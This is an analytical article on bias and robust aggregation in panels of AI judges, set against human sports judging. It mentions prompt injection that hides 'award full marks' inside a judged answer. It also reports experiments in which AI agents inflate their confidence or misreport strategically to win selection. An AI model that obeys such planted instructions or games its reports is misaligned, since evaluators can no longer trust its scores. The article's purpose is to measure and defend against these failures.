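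All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but the size of the bias varied a lot. On the accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the version from the highly ranked university above the other in 25.2 per cent of comparisons and below it in 7.4 per cent, with ties in the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were only 1.7 and 1.1 per cent. A panel of these models would be less biased than its worst member, but the biases wouldn't cancel because they all favour the highly ranked universities.

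The author's affiliation also changed some decisions. QwQ-32B rejected 7.9 per cent of the accepted papers when the author came from a lower-ranked university and 3.2 per cent when the author came from a highly ranked one. One AI review contained the remark "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign".

Whole-number ratings hid part of the preference. With them, Ministral 8B gave the two versions the same rating 94.2 per cent of the time. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probabilities a model assigned to each possible score. With this average, the highly ranked university scored higher in 68.6 per cent of comparisons and lower in 26.6 per cent. The differences could be as small as 0.01 points, so this is evidence of a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one. It could still separate two close papers if a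 panel averages fractional scores.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on one model, GPT-4o-mini, with ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They attributed each paper to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious universities in the same states. The less prestigious affiliations lowered the quality score by about 1 per cent when the model acted as editor and by 0.6 per cent when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, though that result was statistically fragile.

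These effects are small, but a leading journal had already published all ten papers, which means few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline work.

### The same text under another filename

The label can also be an author's name in a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) preregistered his hypotheses and changed only the filename. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four texts, all written by Popov, from 0 to 10. The filename was either neutral or attributed the text to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge rated every combination of text and filename 152 times.

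The scores changed with the filename, but the judges did not consistently favour their own developer's label or punish a rival's. In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by AI models and added another human name, Catherine. The table gives the average effects in points. The last column shows the bias that would remain if a panel of the three judges averaged their scores.

| Labels compared | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Panel mean |
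|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own AI name against rival AI names, human-written texts | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| AI names against neutral or "Sergey", human-written texts | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| AI names against human names, AI-written texts | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

In the first two rows, the judges are biased in different directions, so averaging their scores removes part of the bias. In the third, all three judges mark a text down by about the same amount when the filename credits an AI, so the panel is about as biased as any one of its members.

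The effects on individual texts can also be much larger than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 points lower when it was labelled with the judge's own name than when it was labelled with rivals' names, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Subtracting a judge's average label bias would therefore remove little of the bias in any particular text's score.

The way the judge receives the label matters too. Popov's main experiments put the filename in the prompt. In a small additional test on the exam answer, the label "Claude" raised Claude's score when the filename was in the prompt and lowered it when the judge opened an uploaded file.

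### When two answers swap places

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight AI judges for order bias by swapping the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer often looks appealing. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0 per cent of its verdicts. Four versions of MiniMax each changed between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96), but order affected all of them.

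A flip rate doesn't show how much of the order effect a panel shares. A judge's errors would partly cancel over many comparisons if it leaned towards the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, but not if it generally preferred the first.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured that general preference by giving five models pairs of identical answers. The share of verdicts for the first answer exceeded the share for the second by at most 0.04. This result is only weakly reassuring, because identical answers are easy to call a tie. Order can affect verdicts more when two answers differ but are about equally good.

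In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed judges 500 pairs of answers twice, first with the better answer in first place and then with it in second. After the swap, 7.9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 9.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was one of the three judges on the original PoLL panel. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, but the order clearly had a large effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

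In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept the better answer first and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two, so that the second looked like a correction of the first. This turned between 7.1 and 33.7 per cent of correct verdicts into wrong ones, depending on the judge.

Scoring each answer in a separate prompt avoids the problem because no answer comes first or second. Most reward models already work this way. Separate scoring also removes any effect of the previous item, because the judge keeps no memory between calls. A judge that scores twenty answers in one prompt, however, sees them in order, like a gymnastics judge. With separate scoring, the judge can't compare answers directly, which may make small differences harder to see.

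### Reversing the order for half the panel

If judges do compare answers directly, the panel can counterbalance the order by having half the judges see one answer first and the rest see the other first. Suppose answer A deserves 7.0 and answer B deserves 7.2, and each of four judges adds 0.4 points to whichever answer comes first.

If all four judges see A first, each gives A 7.4 and B 7.2, and the worse answer wins. Adding more judges who see the same order changes nothing. If two of the four see B first, those two give A 7.0 and B 7.6. The panel's means become 7.2 for A and 7.4 for B. The order effect now adds 0.2 points to both answers, so B wins by its true margin of 0.2.

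In general, if $n_A$ judges see A first, $n_B$ see B first and the bonus is $\beta$, the difference between the panel's mean scores is

$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = (q_A - q_B) + \beta\,\frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B}.$$

The last term is zero when the two groups are equal in size. If every judge sees the same order, adding judges does not reduce it.

Counterbalancing works less well with some other aggregation rules:

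| Rule | All four see A first | Two see A first, two see B first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A wins by 0.2 | B wins by 0.2 |
| Median | A wins by 0.2 | B wins by 0.2 |
| Majority vote | A wins 4–0 | Tie, 2–2 |

The vote ties because two judges prefer A by 0.2 and two prefer B by 0.6, and each judge has one vote whatever the size of the preference. The median can fail when the number of judges is odd. If three judges see A first and two see B first, the medians are 7.4 for A and 7.2 for B, so A wins, although B's mean is still higher by 0.12.

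The cancellation also assumes that every judge gives the same bonus to whichever answer it sees first. If the two judges who see A first add 0.4 to A's score, and the two who see B first add only 0.1 to B's, A keeps an unearned advantage of 0.15 in the panel average. Having every judge score both orders and averaging the results removes this advantage as well, but requires twice as many judgments.

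A common alternative, used by Awuni and colleagues, is to record a tie when a judge's verdicts differ between the two orders. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points, though the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the four-judge example, every judge would record a tie, so the rule avoids the wrong answer but doesn't find the right one. Where answers are often close, averaging the scores keeps more information.

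The same idea works for longer lists. If each later place adds 0.02 points and half the judges see a list of eight in reverse, every item gains 0.07 points on average and the ranking is unaffected. Reversal cancels the bias exactly only if the bias grows by the same amount with each place. If judges are cautious only with the first few items, it is safer to rotate the list so that every item appears equally often in every place. Judges at a live competition can't reverse or rotate the order, because they all watch the performances in the same order.

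### Blinding when the style reveals the author

The equivalent remedy for reputation is blinding, which means hiding the author's identity from the judge. A skating judge can't avoid seeing the skater, but an AI judge sees only the text in its prompt, so removing a name is easy. Blinding can make a difference even with human reviewers, who sometimes guess the author. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names lowered acceptance rates for people from top-ranked institutions.

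AI judges can guess who wrote a text too. Without internet access, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of Howell's ten papers. The published versions appeared after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage appeared before then. Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors. Asking the judge who wrote a text is an easy check to add to any benchmark.

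Passing that check isn't enough, because a judge can favour a familiar style without being able to name its source. Popov's second experiment measured the bias that remains when the filename is neutral. He predicted each judge's score for its own family's texts from the judge's general strictness and the family's general writing quality, then compared this with the actual score. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points above the prediction and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 above, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 below.

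The label mattered much less. GPT and Gemini scored their own family's texts only 0.02 and 0.16 points higher under their own name than under a rival's. Hiding the labels would therefore have removed the smaller part of their preference. Some of the rest may reflect real merits that a judge from the same family is better at recognising.

Blinding complements a panel with judges from several developers. Hiding the label removes the penalty for AI authorship that all three judges shared, and averaging across the panel reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own model family's style.

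Neither helps if the whole panel likes the same style. Soumik gave judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a system for adding headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five models strongly preferred Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two human annotators. All four judges would favour a developer whose models format heavily, even if none could tell where an answer came from.

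Formatting that isn't part of the task is easy to strip from every answer before judging, but wording is harder to disguise. Popov mentions favourite phrases, cadence and invisible watermarks as traces that remain after a name is removed. Another model could rewrite all the answers in one style, but that risks changing their quality. When Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite pairs of answers to alter a single surface feature, they kept only the pairs where a stronger model still agreed with the original human preference, which left between 291 and 397 of each 500. The stronger model would have disagreed with some of the human preferences even without the rewriting, but losses this large are a reason to check rewritten answers against the originals before a panel scores them.

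## One judge who exaggerates: trimmed means and medians

Reputation can sway a whole panel at once, but a single judge may also exaggerate strategically, reporting a more extreme score than it believes is right in order to move the result. Trimming drops the scores furthest from the rest, so it seems a natural defence. How well it works depends on which scores remain and on whether judges change their behaviour when they know that extreme scores won't count.

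### How far one judge can move the result

Suppose five judges think a ski jump deserves 17.0, 17.5, 17.5, 18.0 and 18.0. One of the two judges at 17.5 wants the jumper to win and reports 19.5, or even 20, instead.

| Rule | Honest mark of 17.5 | Reports 19.5 | Reports 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 17.67 | 17.83 | 17.83 |
| Median | 17.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

When the judge exaggerates from 17.5 to 19.5, the mean rises by 0.4. Going on to 20 raises it by another 0.1. The trimmed mean rises by about 0.17 at the first step, because the 19.5 is dropped but an 18.0 that would otherwise have been dropped replaces the judge's honest 17.5. The median rises by 0.5 at the first step, more than the mean, because the judge's honest mark was the middle one and the next one up is 18.0. Neither the trimmed mean nor the median changes at the second step.

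In general, let $y_1 \le y_2 \le y_3 \le y_4$ be the other four judges' marks and $x$ the mark of the judge who may exaggerate. Write $[x]_a^b$ for $x$ held between $a$ and $b$, so that any mark above $b$ counts as $b$ and any mark below $a$ counts as $a$. Then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4+x}{5}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean} = \frac{y_2+y_3+[x]_{y_1}^{y_4}}{3}, \qquad \text{median} = [x]_{y_2}^{y_3}.$$

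In the example, the fifth judge can move the mean anywhere from 14.1 to 18.1, the trimmed mean from 17.5 to 17.83, and the median from 17.5 to 18.0. Trimming therefore limits a judge's influence without removing it, and the limit depends on how much the other judges disagree. If the other four had all given 17.5, the fifth judge could not have moved the trimmed mean or the median at all.

How much a judge can gain by exaggerating also depends on the judge's honest mark. A judge who honestly thought the jump deserved 18.0 would gain nothing from reporting 19.5 under either rule, because 18.0 was already at the top of the range. The cap assumes that only one judge exaggerates. If two of the five do, dropping one high mark leaves the other in the average. A rule's resistance to this is measured by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted judges that can push the result arbitrarily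 far.

### Small exaggerations get through

The example used an exaggeration of two points, which is huge when honest marks differ by at most one. A smaller exaggeration is much harder to trim. When a panel of nine drops its highest and lowest marks, each of the remaining seven has a weight of one seventh. If a judge's mark is no more likely than any other to be dropped, it counts seven times out of nine, so its average weight is one ninth, the same as in a plain mean.

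Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, used ten seasons of figure skating marks from 620 judges to calculate how much of one judge's bias remains after trimming. They modelled a panel of nine in which honest marks vary randomly and one judge adds a bonus for a compatriot. If the bonus is the size that the median judge gives, it shifts the trimmed mean by about 97 per cent as much as it shifts the plain mean. If the bonus is larger than those of 95 per cent of judges, the figure is 87.5 per cent.

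Their data also help show whether judges favour compatriots on purpose or from shared taste. On average, judges scored compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did by 1.73 per cent of roughly the best score in that discipline and season, which is 2.3 points for a free dance, where the best scores are around 135. When officials drew the starting order by lot, compatriots who started early got a larger bonus than those who started late. Judges marking an early skater don't yet know how much help the skater will need. Neither taste nor familiarity should depend on a lottery, so Liu and Shen conclude that at least a fifth of the average bonus has some other cause.

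That conclusion isn't certain, because judges may agree more as a competition goes on. In the second part of competitions, the spread of the component marks narrowed by 15 per cent from the first fifth of the field to the last fifth, even among judges with no stake in the skater.

It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the marks given to rivals. Judges marked down skaters who performed soon after the judge's compatriot, but only while the compatriot still had a chance of a good placement. In the second part of competitions, they marked down their compatriot's close rivals by about 0.2 per cent of the scale. This penalty is small compared with the bonus for compatriots, but a skater can have only one compatriot on the panel and may face several judges whose compatriots are close rivals. With three or four such judges, the combined penalty is 36 to 48 per cent of the bonus.

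### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

In ice dance at the Winter Olympics in Milan, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 225.82 points to 224.39, a margin of 1.43. In the free dance, the second of the event's two parts, the French judge gave the French couple 137.45 and the Americans 129.74. According to The Express Tribune (2026), 137.45 was the second-highest total on the panel, and no other judge put the Americans below 130. Pro Football Network reported that five of the nine judges preferred the Americans.

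Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won without the French judge's marks. The judge's free dance marks alone probably don't account for this. Michigan Public's *USA's Madison Chock and Evan Bates win ice dance silver* (2026) reports that the French led by less than a point after the rhythm dance, the first part of the event, so they must have won the free dance by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. On a plain average, removing a judge who scored them 7.71 points higher than the Americans would cut their lead by 0.8 or 0.9 points, which is less than their overall winning margin of 1.43.

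But the same judge also clearly favoured the French couple in the rhythm dance. Liu and Shen estimate that having the French judge on the panel added about 0.8 points to the couple's lead there and 0.6 in the free dance, for a total of 1.4 points, almost exactly the winning margin.

In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026), the International Skating Union (ISU) said it had "full confidence in the scores given". It called a range of scores normal and pointed out that the highest and lowest scores for each element are typically dropped.

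That safeguard applies to single grades, so it could leave many of the French judge's marks for the Americans in place, even though her total for them was the lowest on the panel.

Suppose eight judges grade an element 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the ninth thinks it deserves a 4 but gives it a 5. The rule drops a 3 and only one of the two 5s, so the trimmed mean rises from 3.71 to 3.86, a seventh of a grade. A plain mean would have risen by only a ninth. Trimming therefore increases the effect of an exaggeration that stays within the range of the other judges' grades.

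Trimming whole totals wouldn't have changed the result either. Liu and Shen tried it for every part of every skating event in Milan, and the winner was the same under both methods every time. They estimate that trimming left 86 to 96 per cent of the French judge's bias in her marks for the French and American couples. The ISU's rule worked as designed, but it offers little protection in a contest this close.

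A majority vote would have limited her influence more. In the free dance, her preference for the French couple would have counted as one vote whether she put them ahead by 7.71 points or 0.1, and the Americans would have won that part by five votes to four. But a majority vote also ignores how large a difference honest judges see.

None of this shows that the French judge was dishonest or that the Americans deserved to win. Judges from the other two countries on the podium have favoured their own couples at least as much. At championships and Olympics with randomly drawn panels, Liu and Shen put the average bonus in the free dance at 1.4 per cent for French judges, 2.6 for American judges and 3.7 for Canadian judges. In the rhythm dance, it was 2.6 per cent for French judges, 3.4 for American judges and 3.0 for Canadian judges. The main difference in Milan was the draw, which put the French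 judge on the panel for both dances and the American judge on it for only the free dance.

Liu and Shen then rescored the event with every panel that the draw could have produced. Allowing for random variation in the marks, the French couple led the rhythm dance on 65 per cent of panels that included the French judge but not the American, 12 per cent of those that included the American but not the French, and 24 per cent of those with neither. The gold medal went to a different couple in 45 to 57 per cent of redraws, depending on how they modelled honest disagreement. But honest disagreement alone can change a result this close. In a separate simulation that took the official scores as correct and assumed no judge was biased, the French couple still lost the title in about a third of redraws.

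### What Moulin proved about the median

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that a median can remove the incentive to exaggerate. His result rests on three premises:

1. The panel's result is a single number, such as the style mark for one jump.
2. Each judge has a favourite result, and likes other results less the further they lie from it on either side.
3. The result is the median of the marks that the judges report.

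If all three hold, no judge can do better than to report its favourite result, whatever the others report. Economists call preferences of this kind single-peaked and a rule with this property strategy-proof. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) applies both ideas to choosing a site for a public facility. For example, if everyone on a street wants a new library close to home, and it is built at the median of the addresses they report, nobody can bring it closer by giving a false address.

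A judge can't move the median closer to its preferred result by exaggerating. Suppose a judge's preferred result is 17.0, and the others report 17.5, 17.5, 18.0 and 18.0. If the judge reports 17.0, the median is 17.5. Reporting 10 leaves the median at 17.5, because the judge is already below the middle. Reporting anything above 17.5 raises the median, moving it further from 17.0. The same argument works in reverse for a judge above the median, and a judge whose preferred result is the median already gets it by reporting honestly.

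The mean is not strategy-proof. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that a panel member who thinks the others' estimates are too high can pull the average down by reporting an estimate below their true one. In the ski jumping example, a judge who believes the result should be 17.5 sees a mean of 17.6, and can bring it to exactly 17.5 by reporting 17.0. The same false report lowers the trimmed mean from 17.67 to 17.5. Even a judge with no favourite athlete therefore has a reason to misreport under both rules, while the median gives that judge 17.5 for an honest mark. Rules that always take some other fixed place in the ranking of marks, such as the second lowest, are also strategy-proof.

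### A partisan judge wants a different result

Moulin's theorem gives judges a reason to report honestly only if they want the result to be close to the mark they think is deserved. A partisan who thinks a compatriot's jump deserves 17.5 may want the result to be 20. This preference is still single-peaked, with its peak at the top of the scale, so the theorem applies, but the partisan's best report is 20. When economists say that voters report sincerely under the median, they mean that voters report the result they want, even if they think a different mark is deserved.

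A partisan judge may also care less about the mark than about who wins. That breaks the first premise, because the outcome then depends on both the compatriot's result and the rival's. The natural strategy is to mark the compatriot up and the rival down, as skating judges seem to do.

With a partisan on the panel, the median protects the result only by capping how far that judge can move it, but the cap can still be valuable. In the committee experiment by Zaman and colleagues, Claude gave its favourite 62 points and no neutral agent gave more than 34. A trimmed mean would have counted the 62 as 34 at most, and a median would have kept the result between the two middle neutral scores. Both methods depend on the other judges being independent, since three partisans out of five can set the median themselves.

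### Laboratory tests

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) summarises two laboratory experiments on how people report under different rules. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) found that people reported sincerely significantly more often under the median than under the mean. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2023) varied how many extreme reports the rule dropped. Their participants always misreported to some extent, but as trimming increased, the dishonest reports moved closer to the results they wanted.

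These findings fit Moulin's theorem, but the experiments also satisfied its main premise, because each participant had a preferred way to divide a budget between public projects. Participants were asked to report that preference, so doing so counted as sincere. A sports judge is supposed to report how good a performance was, and a partisan judge who reports a preferred result instead is cheating. The experiments therefore can't show whether trimming makes partisans more honest.

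Trimming might discourage judges from exaggerating, because they may want to look impartial and a trimmed mark can look like a sign of bias. But partisan judges also have a reason to exaggerate anyway. Even if the rule drops a partisan's high mark, a colleague's high mark that would otherwise have been dropped then counts toward the average.

### Trimming in freeski halfpipe

Krumer and colleagues studied judging in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, because its judges had worked both with and without trimming. Each judge gives a run a single score out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five judges' scores. From then on, panels had six or occasionally seven judges, and the rule dropped the highest and lowest scores. The official results list every score, with the dropped ones crossed out.

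The data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympics between 2012/13 and 2023/24. The researchers measured national bias by comparing scores for the same run, allowing for changes in each judge's strictness from season to season. The table gives the bias in points.

| Competitions | Before trimming | After trimming | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 |
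| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 |
| Men's qualifications | 0.214 | 0.136 | −0.078 |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 |
| Women's qualifications | 0.387 | −0.016 | −0.403 |

Overall, trimming reduced the bias by about two thirds, and it was no longer statistically significant. Krumer and colleagues also counted how often judges gave a compatriot the highest score on the panel. Without bias, this should happen 20 per cent of the time on a panel of five, but it happened about 28 per cent of the time. On a panel of six, it should happen 16.7 per cent of the time, but it happened 19.4 per cent of the time for men and 21.2 per cent for women. Only the women's figure was still significantly too high.

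However, the fall in the bias was not statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.168, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.57 points to a rise of 0.09. A bias that is significant in one period and not in the next may not have changed. Of the table's five rows, only the men's finals show a change significant at the 5 per cent level. In the women's finals, where the stakes were just as high, the estimate hardly changed, though it is very imprecise.

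### Did trimming cause the fall?

Krumer and colleagues argue that trimming made judges more honest, perhaps because judges care about their reputation and don't want others to see their scores crossed out. But other things that changed around the same time may also explain the result.

The panel grew from five judges to six. If the new judge sometimes agrees with the compatriot judge, the measured bias shrinks even though nobody behaves differently. Suppose the compatriot judge gives 80 and the other four give 75, a gap of 5 points. If the sixth judge also gives 80, the average of the other five rises to 76 and the gap falls to 4. Krumer and colleagues show that this effect can reduce the measured bias by at most 20 per cent, so it can't explain the estimated fall of 66 per cent. But the real fall may have been much smaller than the estimate, because a fall of 20 per cent is also well within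 the margin of error.

The judges also changed. Of the 55 judges in the study, 29 served before the reform and 38 after it, so only 12 served in both periods. The newer judges may have been less biased, and allowing for each judge's strictness doesn't rule this out, because judges also differ in how much they favour compatriots.

From about 2019/20, the head judge also received an automatic alert when the gaps between scores were unusually large. This could discourage exaggeration much as trimming does, and it came so soon after trimming that the data can hardly separate the two. However, the spread of the judges' scores for the same run did not shrink, which counts against both explanations. If judges were afraid of standing out, we would expect all of them to move towards the middle, not only those with a compatriot in the event. Perhaps only judges whom others might suspect of favouritism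 worry about standing out.

Figure skating used trimmed means throughout the ten seasons that Liu and Shen studied, but its average bonus for compatriots still fell, from 2.43 per cent of the scale before 2018/19 to 1.92 per cent in the following seasons and 1.44 per cent from 2021/22. The first drop came in the same season as the halfpipe reform, after the suspension of two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics. The ISU had also begun to require reports of suspected bias at every competition. National bias can evidently fall without any change in trimming. It has also persisted for years in skating and ski jumping, even though their panels trim.

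The halfpipe study makes it plausible that trimming deters biased judging, especially in men's finals, but its evidence for causation is weak. Snowboard halfpipe would make a good control group because it has always used trimming. If its judges also became less biased over the same years, something other than the new rule probably caused the decline.

### Do AI judges respond to the rule?

Crossing out an AI judge's scores is unlikely to deter it from exaggerating, which it could still do if its prompt gives it a goal and explains how the panel combines the scores. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models vote strategically in elections. Each model receives its own preferences, the other four voters' ballots and the voting rule. A program then tries every possible ballot to check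 whether a dishonest one would have given the model a better result.

The benchmark has 600 elections under five voting rules, and in half of them a voter can get a better result by voting dishonestly than by voting honestly. Depending on the prompt, the model is told to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember the importance of honest voting, or to act as an expert on voting. But Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published only the design and some baselines, with no results for language models. A voter who fills in ballots at random gets a better result in 22 per cent of the elections where that is possible, so a model would have to exceed that rate to show strategic skill. The benchmark's rules also choose a winner from several candidates instead of averaging scores.

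Two other experiments show that language models do respond to rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents for people who wanted a job or a school place. Each agent submitted a ranked list of choices, and a rule assigned the places. In comparable markets, the agents reported their true preferences 95 per cent of the time under a strategy-proof rule and 87 per cent under a rule that they could sometimes manipulate. They were much less truthful under the Boston rule, which is easy to manipulate, and those who misreported under it often got a better place.

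By contrast, people in an earlier experiment were truthful about 55 per cent of the time under the strategy-proof rule and 70 per cent under the one that could sometimes be manipulated. AI agents may therefore follow economic theory more closely than human judges do. Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. But under another strategy-proof rule, Gemini's agents were mostly truthful only 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

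Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested exaggeration more directly in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Six AI agents each found material to answer a query and reported how confident they were that it was relevant. The system selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence. When told that selection would be rewarded, agents reported confidence that was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than under a neutral prompt. Almost 96 per cent of the agents that could reach the top two by exaggerating did so.

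The researchers then added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They used a proper scoring rule, which on its own pays an agent most, on average, for reporting what it believes. The exaggeration fell to 0.070, but about half of the agents still pushed themselves into the top two. The reason is a mismatch between the penalty and the prize. If an agent overstates its confidence by $d$, the expected penalty is $\eta d^2$, where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. If selection is worth $b$, exaggerating pays whenever

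$$b > \eta d^2 .$$

With $\eta = 1$, overstating by 0.1 lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.01, so an agent just below the cut-off has reason to do it even for a small prize. A trimmed mean has a similar weakness, since it is least effective against the small exaggerations that decide close contests.

The remedy was to cancel the benefit of being selected, leaving only the penalty for inaccuracy. When agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, the average distance between their reports and their earlier beliefs fell from 0.325 to 0.007. The remedy works only if the organiser knows what the agent stands to gain and can check some answers afterwards.

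The prompts in both experiments told the agents that they had something to gain. An ordinary AI judge scores an answer without knowing the other judges' scores or how the panel will combine them, so it has little opportunity to be strategic. Organisers can preserve this by leaving the combining rule out of the prompt, which a sport with a public rulebook can't do. Neither experiment used a mean, trimmed mean or median of several judges' scores, so it is still unknown whether an AI judge with a favourite would exaggerate less under trimming.

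The cap works whatever the judge's motives, but only if the panel is large enough. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, takes the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the score. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. Using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on the two criteria that depend most on professional judgment.

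When *DLawBench* excludes a judge from the same developer as the model under test, it takes the mean of the remaining two judges' scores. Recusal removes one possible source of bias, but it also removes the cap on one judge's influence. With two judges, each point one judge adds raises the result by half a point, up to the end of the scale. A panel that expects to lose a judge to recusal should therefore start with at least four, so that at least three remain and the median can still limit how far one judge can move the result.

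## Broken and corrupted judges: averages that withstand outliers

A broken judge has no goal, unlike one that exaggerates to get a particular result. It may return text that the scoring program can't read, refuse to score an answer, give everything top marks or confuse one attribute with another. An attacker can also take over a judge, for example by prompt injection, which here means hiding an instruction such as "award full marks" in the answer being judged. Crossing out scores might embarrass a human partisan, but it can't deter a malfunction, so the aggregation rule can only limit the damage.

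Unreadable output is the easiest of these failures to count. In their RoPoLL (Robust Panel of LLM Judges) paper of June 2026, Acharya and colleagues used 13 openly available models as judges. On average, the models' output was unreadable for 0.6 per cent of answers in one dataset, 3.4 per cent in another and none in a third. For the smallest model, Gemma 4B, the figure in the second dataset was 33 per cent. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models, including proprietary ones, gave no usable label in 9.7 per cent of cases. If the scoring program records unreadable output as zero, a formatting mistake counts as the worst possible score.

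### The contamination model

Statisticians describe such failures with a contamination model. For each answer, a judge is sound with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and corrupted with probability $\varepsilon$. Its score $x_i$ then follows the mixture

$$x_i \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q .$$

$P$ is the distribution of a sound judge's scores, which centre on the true quality $q$. $Q$ is the distribution of a corrupted judge's scores and can be anything at all. If corrupted scores average $m$, the expected value of the panel's mean is

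$$q + \varepsilon\,(m - q).$$

Suppose an answer deserves 4 and each judge has a 10 per cent chance of returning unreadable output, which counts as 0. The mean score is then 3.6 on average whether the panel has three judges or 300, so adding judges doesn't reduce the bias.

Real judges don't all fit the model's categories of sound and broken. On one dataset, Claude models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the reference, while Gemma 4B and some other small models scored it too high by similar amounts. For a judge that is always half a point too strict, the correction for strictness that recusal requires would be more suitable than a rule for outliers.

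### How many bad judges each rule can take

The table gives each rule's breakdown point, the number of corrupted judges needed to push the result arbitrarily far, for three panel sizes. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest scores. The last two rows are for judges who score several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Separate medians, also called the coordinate-wise median, take the median of each attribute on its own, while the geometric median treats each judge's scores as a single point.

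| Rule | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate medians | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A trimmed mean can withstand more failed judges if it drops more scores, but someone must decide in advance how many judges might fail. Both medians withstand any minority without that choice. As panels grow, their breakdown point approaches one half, the value that *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016) lists for both. No reasonable rule can do better, because a corrupted majority that agrees on a false score looks the same as a sound majority.

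### What the geometric median adds

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' scores. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list of scores from judge $i$, it is

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}_i \rVert .$$

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median as a tug-of-war in which every judge pulls the result towards its own scores with the same force, regardless of distance. The result settles where the pulls cancel. A minority can't move the result arbitrarily far, because if it were far from the sound judges' scores, those judges would all pull it back in nearly the same direction and outweigh the minority.

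Suppose five judges score an answer from 0 to 5 for thoroughness and concision. Four reliable judges give (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), so the judges who find the answer more thorough also find it less concise. The centre of these four scores is (2.5, 2.5). The fifth judge is too generous and gives (4, 4) or, in a worse case, (5, 5).

| Rule | Fifth judge gives (4, 4) | Fifth judge gives (5, 5) |
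|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2.8, 2.8) | (3.0, 3.0) |
| Separate medians | (3.0, 3.0) | (3.0, 3.0) |
| Geometric median | (2.7, 2.7) | (2.7, 2.7) |

A 4 isn't unusual for either attribute, because a sound judge gave one too. Only the combination of scores is unusual. Separate medians don't account for combinations, so in the first case they do even worse than the mean. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) uses a similar example to show that checking one variable at a time can miss an obvious outlier.

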